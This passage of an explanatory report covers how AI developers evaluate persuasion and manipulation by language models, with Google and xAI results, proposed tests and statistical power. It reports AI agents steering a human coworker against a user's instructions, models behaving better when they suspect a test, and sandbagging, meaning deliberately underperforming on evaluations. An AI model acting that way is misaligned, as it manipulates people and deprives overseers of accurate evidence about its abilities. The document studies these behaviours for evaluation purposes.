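European rules also focus on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and that the code of practice defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so a developer has to judge from much smaller effects whether a model would cause it.

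### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model might reach this level before the next full assessment. Like OpenAI, Google calls this work exploratory.

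The level covers people who misuse a model. Google assesses misaligned models separately, by how well they understand their own situation and get around oversight. Persuading a supervisor might count as getting around oversight, but it isn't in either definition.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain, some of whom talked to a model instructed to persuade them while others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On most measures, both models changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. There was no significant difference between the two models, and the results did not come near the alert threshold.

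Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20% of people changed sides after reading the cards, the odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, so about 47% would change sides after talking to the model. But if only 2% changed sides after reading the cards, about 7% would after talking to the model. The model card doesn't give these percentages or the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 is to causing concern.

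### Willingness and a word game

Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things such as joining a violent movement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Kowal and colleagues note that in August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of such cases. Willingness can change a great deal in six months, so a developer has to test it again with each release.

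Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents that pursue their own aims against a user's instructions, sometimes by steering a human coworker. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven areas of risk, including persuasion and manipulation.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on a game from OpenAI called MakeMeSay. One AI has 15 turns to get another to say a secret word without using the word itself, and loses if the other guesses what it is. With "umbrella", for example, it might ask what people carry when it rains. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model which does badly at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

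That conclusion doesn't follow. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their policy experiments, in which AI was on average more persuasive than professional canvassers. Unless Grok was much weaker than the other models, the game failed to detect an ability that a direct test on people would have found. Getting a chatbot to say a word like "umbrella" probably takes a different skill from changing a person's mind about a policy like rail fares.

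### Tests that volume can't win

A model that persuades people by making more factual claims than a human could type is a concern, but its success isn't evidence that it understands their minds. Early warning of that understanding has to come from tests in which extra facts don't help, or in which understanding the listener improves the model's performance.

Moore and colleagues designed a persuasion game that penalizes irrelevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at persuading the game's target, a computer program, when the program's preferences were hidden. A later model that often won under the same conditions would have learned to find out what its target wants and plan around it. If a model won only when it could see the preferences, that would point to a weakness in gathering information. A model that failed either way might just be unable to solve the puzzle.

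This test also costs little to run. Moore and colleagues generated their puzzles by computer, so a developer could make new ones that no model had seen in training. A few dozen games would be enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from the 7.5% that random guessing can achieve. Using a program as the target, the developer could test every version of a model during training. If the score rose sharply, the developer could then run the more expensive tests on people.

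Limiting an AI to human speed and message length also removes most of the advantage it gets from writing more. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI tied with coached debaters under these limits, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. If the AI clearly led in a repeat of the test, that would mean it was choosing its words better than some of the best debaters in the world.

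The AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI probably still wrote more words per conversation. A stricter version would limit the total words in each conversation. Even then, a lead could come from better arguments rather than a better model of the listener.

### The same appeal with the right, the wrong and no information

To test whether knowledge of the listener matters, researchers can give a model true, false or no information about a person while keeping its instructions the same. All three versions are necessary. In Caffier's first experiment with charity appeals, comparing only true and false profiles would have made personalisation look useful when the true profiles had merely avoided the errors in the false ones.

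For an assistant with memory, the equivalent is to run it with its notes about the user, with no notes, and with notes about a stranger of similar age, sex and politics who has agreed to share them. If the user's notes worked much better than the stranger's, the assistant would be using something more personal than a stereotype.

### An opponent that changes

Games like those designed by Zhang and Sarkar could show whether a model adjusts to how deeply its opponent reasons. The researchers rule out an earlier bargaining game, in which two players divide a pile of items, because a player who reasons two steps ahead looks exactly like one who doesn't reason at all. The best reply to any claim is to take whatever the other player leaves, and the best reply to that reply is the original claim.

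In one of their own games, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20, which is also the number of points they get. A player gets 10 extra points for being exactly 3 below the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra for being exactly 7 above the neighbour on the right. If everyone else picks 20, the best choice is 17. Repeating this reasoning gives

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

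before the sequence returns to 20. A model that has only noticed the pattern of subtracting 3 will go from 11 to 8, while one that works out the payoffs will jump to 18.

An opponent could also change depth halfway through a match without warning. To measure how quickly a model revises its picture of an opponent, evaluators could count the rounds it needs to adjust and compare it with people given the same time to think. A model that adjusted quickly to programs would still need testing against people, because people change their minds for reasons no formula covers.

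### Longer trials

A trial would be more informative than the eight-week experiment on covert political argument if it recorded how often each participant came across the hidden argument. Researchers could then distinguish a strong effect on a few people from a weak effect on everyone.

Such a trial should also cover subjects that people often bring to a chatbot, such as purchases and relationships. Researchers would have to decide before the trial began which participants to count as vulnerable. Otherwise, they could search through dozens of groups afterwards and find one that, by chance, seemed to have shifted a lot.

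### Measuring the gap in both directions

None of these tests measures the gap between how well AI models people and how well people model AI. For that, researchers could give a group of people and an AI model the same questions, and ask each side to predict the other's answers. The researchers could then scale each score in the same way as Park's results, from a baseline *B* to a ceiling *C*. If *A* is the accuracy of the predictions, the scaled score is

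*S* = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*),

and the gap is

*G* = *S*(AI predicting people) − *S*(people predicting AI).

When the AI predicts a person, the baseline is the most common answer among people, and the ceiling is how often the person gives the same answer two weeks later. When a person predicts the AI, the baseline can be the most common answer among other leading models, and the ceiling is how often the AI gives the same answer when researchers repeat the question.

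The numbers in this table are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Questions | Who predicts whom | Baseline | Accuracy | Ceiling | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | AI predicts people | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Opinions | Users predict AI | 65% | 71% | 95% | 20% |
| Opinions | Developers predict AI | 65% | 89% | 95% | 80% |
| Choices with money | AI predicts people | 55% | 57% | 75% | 10% |
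| Choices with money | Users predict AI | 55% | 63% | 95% | 20% |
| Choices with money | Developers predict AI | 55% | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| Cheating when it is easy | AI predicts people | 60% | 66% | 80% | 30% |
| Cheating when it is easy | Users predict AI | 60% | 63% | 90% | 10% |
| Cheating when it is easy | Developers predict AI | 60% | 66% | 90% | 20% |

Users predict the AI's opinions with 71% accuracy, and the AI predicts people's with 70%. But the AI's opinions are much more consistent than people's, so users miss most of what they could have predicted. When scores are scaled for consistency, the AI scores 30 points higher than users. Developers, who can first run the model on similar questions, score 30 points higher than the AI.

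The result also depends on the type of question, which a single overall figure would not show. On questions about choices with money at stake, the AI predicts people so poorly that even ordinary users are 10 points ahead. It is ahead of both users and developers on questions about cheating, because in this example the developers' methods don't help them much in predicting behaviour the model may hide.

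The right human comparison group depends on the risk being tested. For a chatbot that might manipulate its customers, it is ordinary users. For Brunnermeier's scenario, the comparison should be with the best understanding society can put together from developers, outside researchers and any AI tools they trust. In either case, studying people who had never used the model would exaggerate the gap.

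### Making the comparison fair

The two sides also need comparable information. An AI that has read a two-hour interview with someone should be compared with a person who has spent about two hours with the AI. Researchers could then give both sides more information to see which learns faster.

Scaled scores become unreliable when the baseline and ceiling are close together. If the baseline is 75% and the ceiling 80%, one extra point of accuracy adds 20 points to the score. The best questions are ones on which people disagree with each other but rarely change their own minds. A very good predictor could score more than 100% if it is right more often than the target repeats its own answers.

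Predicting answers to a survey is still easier than predicting how someone will react to an attempt to influence them. To measure how well an AI predicts these reactions, researchers could randomly assign arguments to people and have the AI predict in advance how much each person's opinion would change. People could predict how the AI's behaviour would change when its instructions changed. Researchers can restart an AI and repeat the experiment to estimate the highest accuracy those predictions could reach, but they can't repeat it with a person who has already heard the argument. For people, then, they could show only how far the AI's predictions beat a guess that everyone's opinion would change by the average amount.

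### Models that hold back and users that don't exist

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which matters most when researchers want to know whether it manipulates people unprompted. When researchers tell the model to be as persuasive as it can, the greater risk is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. A falling score, like Grok's in the word game, might mean less ability, less willingness or a poor attempt. Researchers could check for sandbagging by training the model briefly on the task or rewarding it with points for success. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it had been holding back.

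Developers often save time and money by replacing human participants with AI systems that play users, but this can distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones, whether or not it was instructed to use them. They think the two kinds of user probably behaved differently in conversation. A developer who relied on the simulations would have overestimated how often the model uses these cues with real people.

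Simulations might also underestimate how often manipulation succeeds. Peng's digital twins gave less varied answers than the people they imitated, so simulated users may not include the unusually trusting or lonely people a manipulative model would find among real users. Researchers can add such people to the simulation, as Williams and colleagues did, but the result then depends on how the researchers imagined them.

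Simulated users are still useful for choosing what to test on people. A developer could try ten versions of a model on both simulated and real users. If the same versions were most persuasive to both groups, the simulation would be good enough to screen the next ten. The developer would need to repeat the comparison after changing the simulated users or before testing a very different kind of model.

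AI judges need similar checks. Akbulut and colleagues compared their AI judge with 5,401 human judgments of individual cues before using it to count manipulative cues. They checked it only on conversations about public policy, so they did not use it to count cues in the finance and health conversations.

### What researchers may do to people

To keep the stakes low, Akbulut and colleagues let participants believe they were giving up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group or try a food supplement. The groups and supplements were fictional. The researchers explained this afterwards in a video and used a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

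These precautions limit how far the results apply outside a laboratory. People may guard a pension more carefully than part of a £3 bonus. In the policy experiments, participants also weren't allowed to leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the campaign group didn't exist. Outside a laboratory, people can look up a claim or ask a friend. The experiment could therefore overstate a model's influence in one way and understate it in another.

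King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects such as deeply held personal beliefs. To test covert influence, researchers could ask people in advance whether a chatbot may sometimes try to influence them over the next two months, without saying when or about what. Participants could leave at any time and would learn everything at the end. The warning would put some of them on guard, so the measured effect would probably be smaller than in real life. That limitation is acceptable to avoid another secret experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit.

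Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, while Britain and the United States were more alike. A model that passed a test on British volunteers, as Gemini 3 Pro did, might still have a much larger effect in India.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects take a great many participants to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of *d* points between two groups, researchers need about

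*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes of opinion. The margins of error reported by Hackenburg and colleagues imply that *s* is roughly 18 points.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4 points, about the AI's lead over coached debaters | 320 |
| 1 point | 5,100 |
| 0.43 points, the average gain from personalisation in 2025 | 27,000 |

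A large effect on a few people is no easier to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, each group of 2,500 people in a trial will include about 50 of them, which is only enough to detect a difference of 10 points or more.

This affects how to read Google's results. In its British study, Google had 421 people talk to a model. Even if that many had talked to each version of Gemini, the test could reliably have detected only a difference of about

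2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 421) ≈ 10 percentage points

on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The lack of a significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is good evidence against a huge improvement but weak evidence against a modest one.

If every new model were 3 points more persuasive than the last, a test of this size would probably find no significant difference each time, even though the total increase after five models would be 15 points. Developers can avoid missing this increase by keeping an old model available and testing every new one against it as well as against its immediate predecessor.

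### Tests that go out of date

The human side of the comparison also changes. People may learn to discount a chatbot's long lists of facts, or they may come to trust chatbots more with daily use. A debater who practises against AI for a year may do better than one who had two sessions with a coaching tool. Researchers should test new people alongside each new model, since comparing a 2027 model with human scores from 2025 could make the model look stronger or weaker than it is.

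Developers can also replace a model within months. Google published results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and for its successor in February 2026. An eight-week trial would take up most of that interval, and a follow-up after ten months would describe a model that few people still used. Quick tests against programs would therefore have to provide the first warning, and longer trials would check whether it applied to people.

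### What should raise the alarm

| Test | Worrying result | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion with the target's mind hidden | Success well above chance, with questions chosen to find out what the target wants | Chance-level results despite serious attempts to improve them |
| Persuasion at human speed and length | A clear lead over coached experts | A tie or a loss, with a small margin of error |
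| True, false and missing information | True information helps far more than a similar stranger's | Little difference between true and missing information |
| Opponents of changing depth | Faster adjustment than people make, including against real people | Slow adjustment, or success only against programs |
| Long covert trial | Large effects on people who met the hidden argument | Small effects even on them |
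| Prediction in both directions | AI's lead over developers grows from one model to the next | Developers keep their lead, including on behaviour a model might hide |

A single worrying result could have an innocent explanation. A model might outperform people at human speed because it knows more about the subject, or adjust well in games because it is good at arithmetic. It would be alarming if a model outperformed people at human speed, benefited greatly from true personal information, and also got better at working out what a hidden target wants. Together, these results would mean that AI had begun to persuade people by understanding them, and the evidence that personalisation adds little would no longer apply.

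That would still describe an ability rather than an intention. It would become urgent if the same model manipulated people without being told to, or if developers were getting worse at predicting its behaviour. A model with modest social insight that often tried to mislead people would also need attention, because it could succeed through persistence.

Reassurance requires more evidence than alarm does. A tie with human experts means little if the test was too small to detect the model's lead or if the model deliberately underperformed. The result also applies only to the people, subjects and conversation lengths tested. The most reassuring pattern would be several well-powered tests in different countries that found no benefit from personal information, and steady improvement in developers' predictions.

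Developers should publish their thresholds before they see the results. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits to assessing how close it is to the dangerous level and preparing a response. Google may also reset the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. Resetting it could be reasonable if the test is too sensitive, but without a published number, nobody outside Google could tell how far the threshold had moved.
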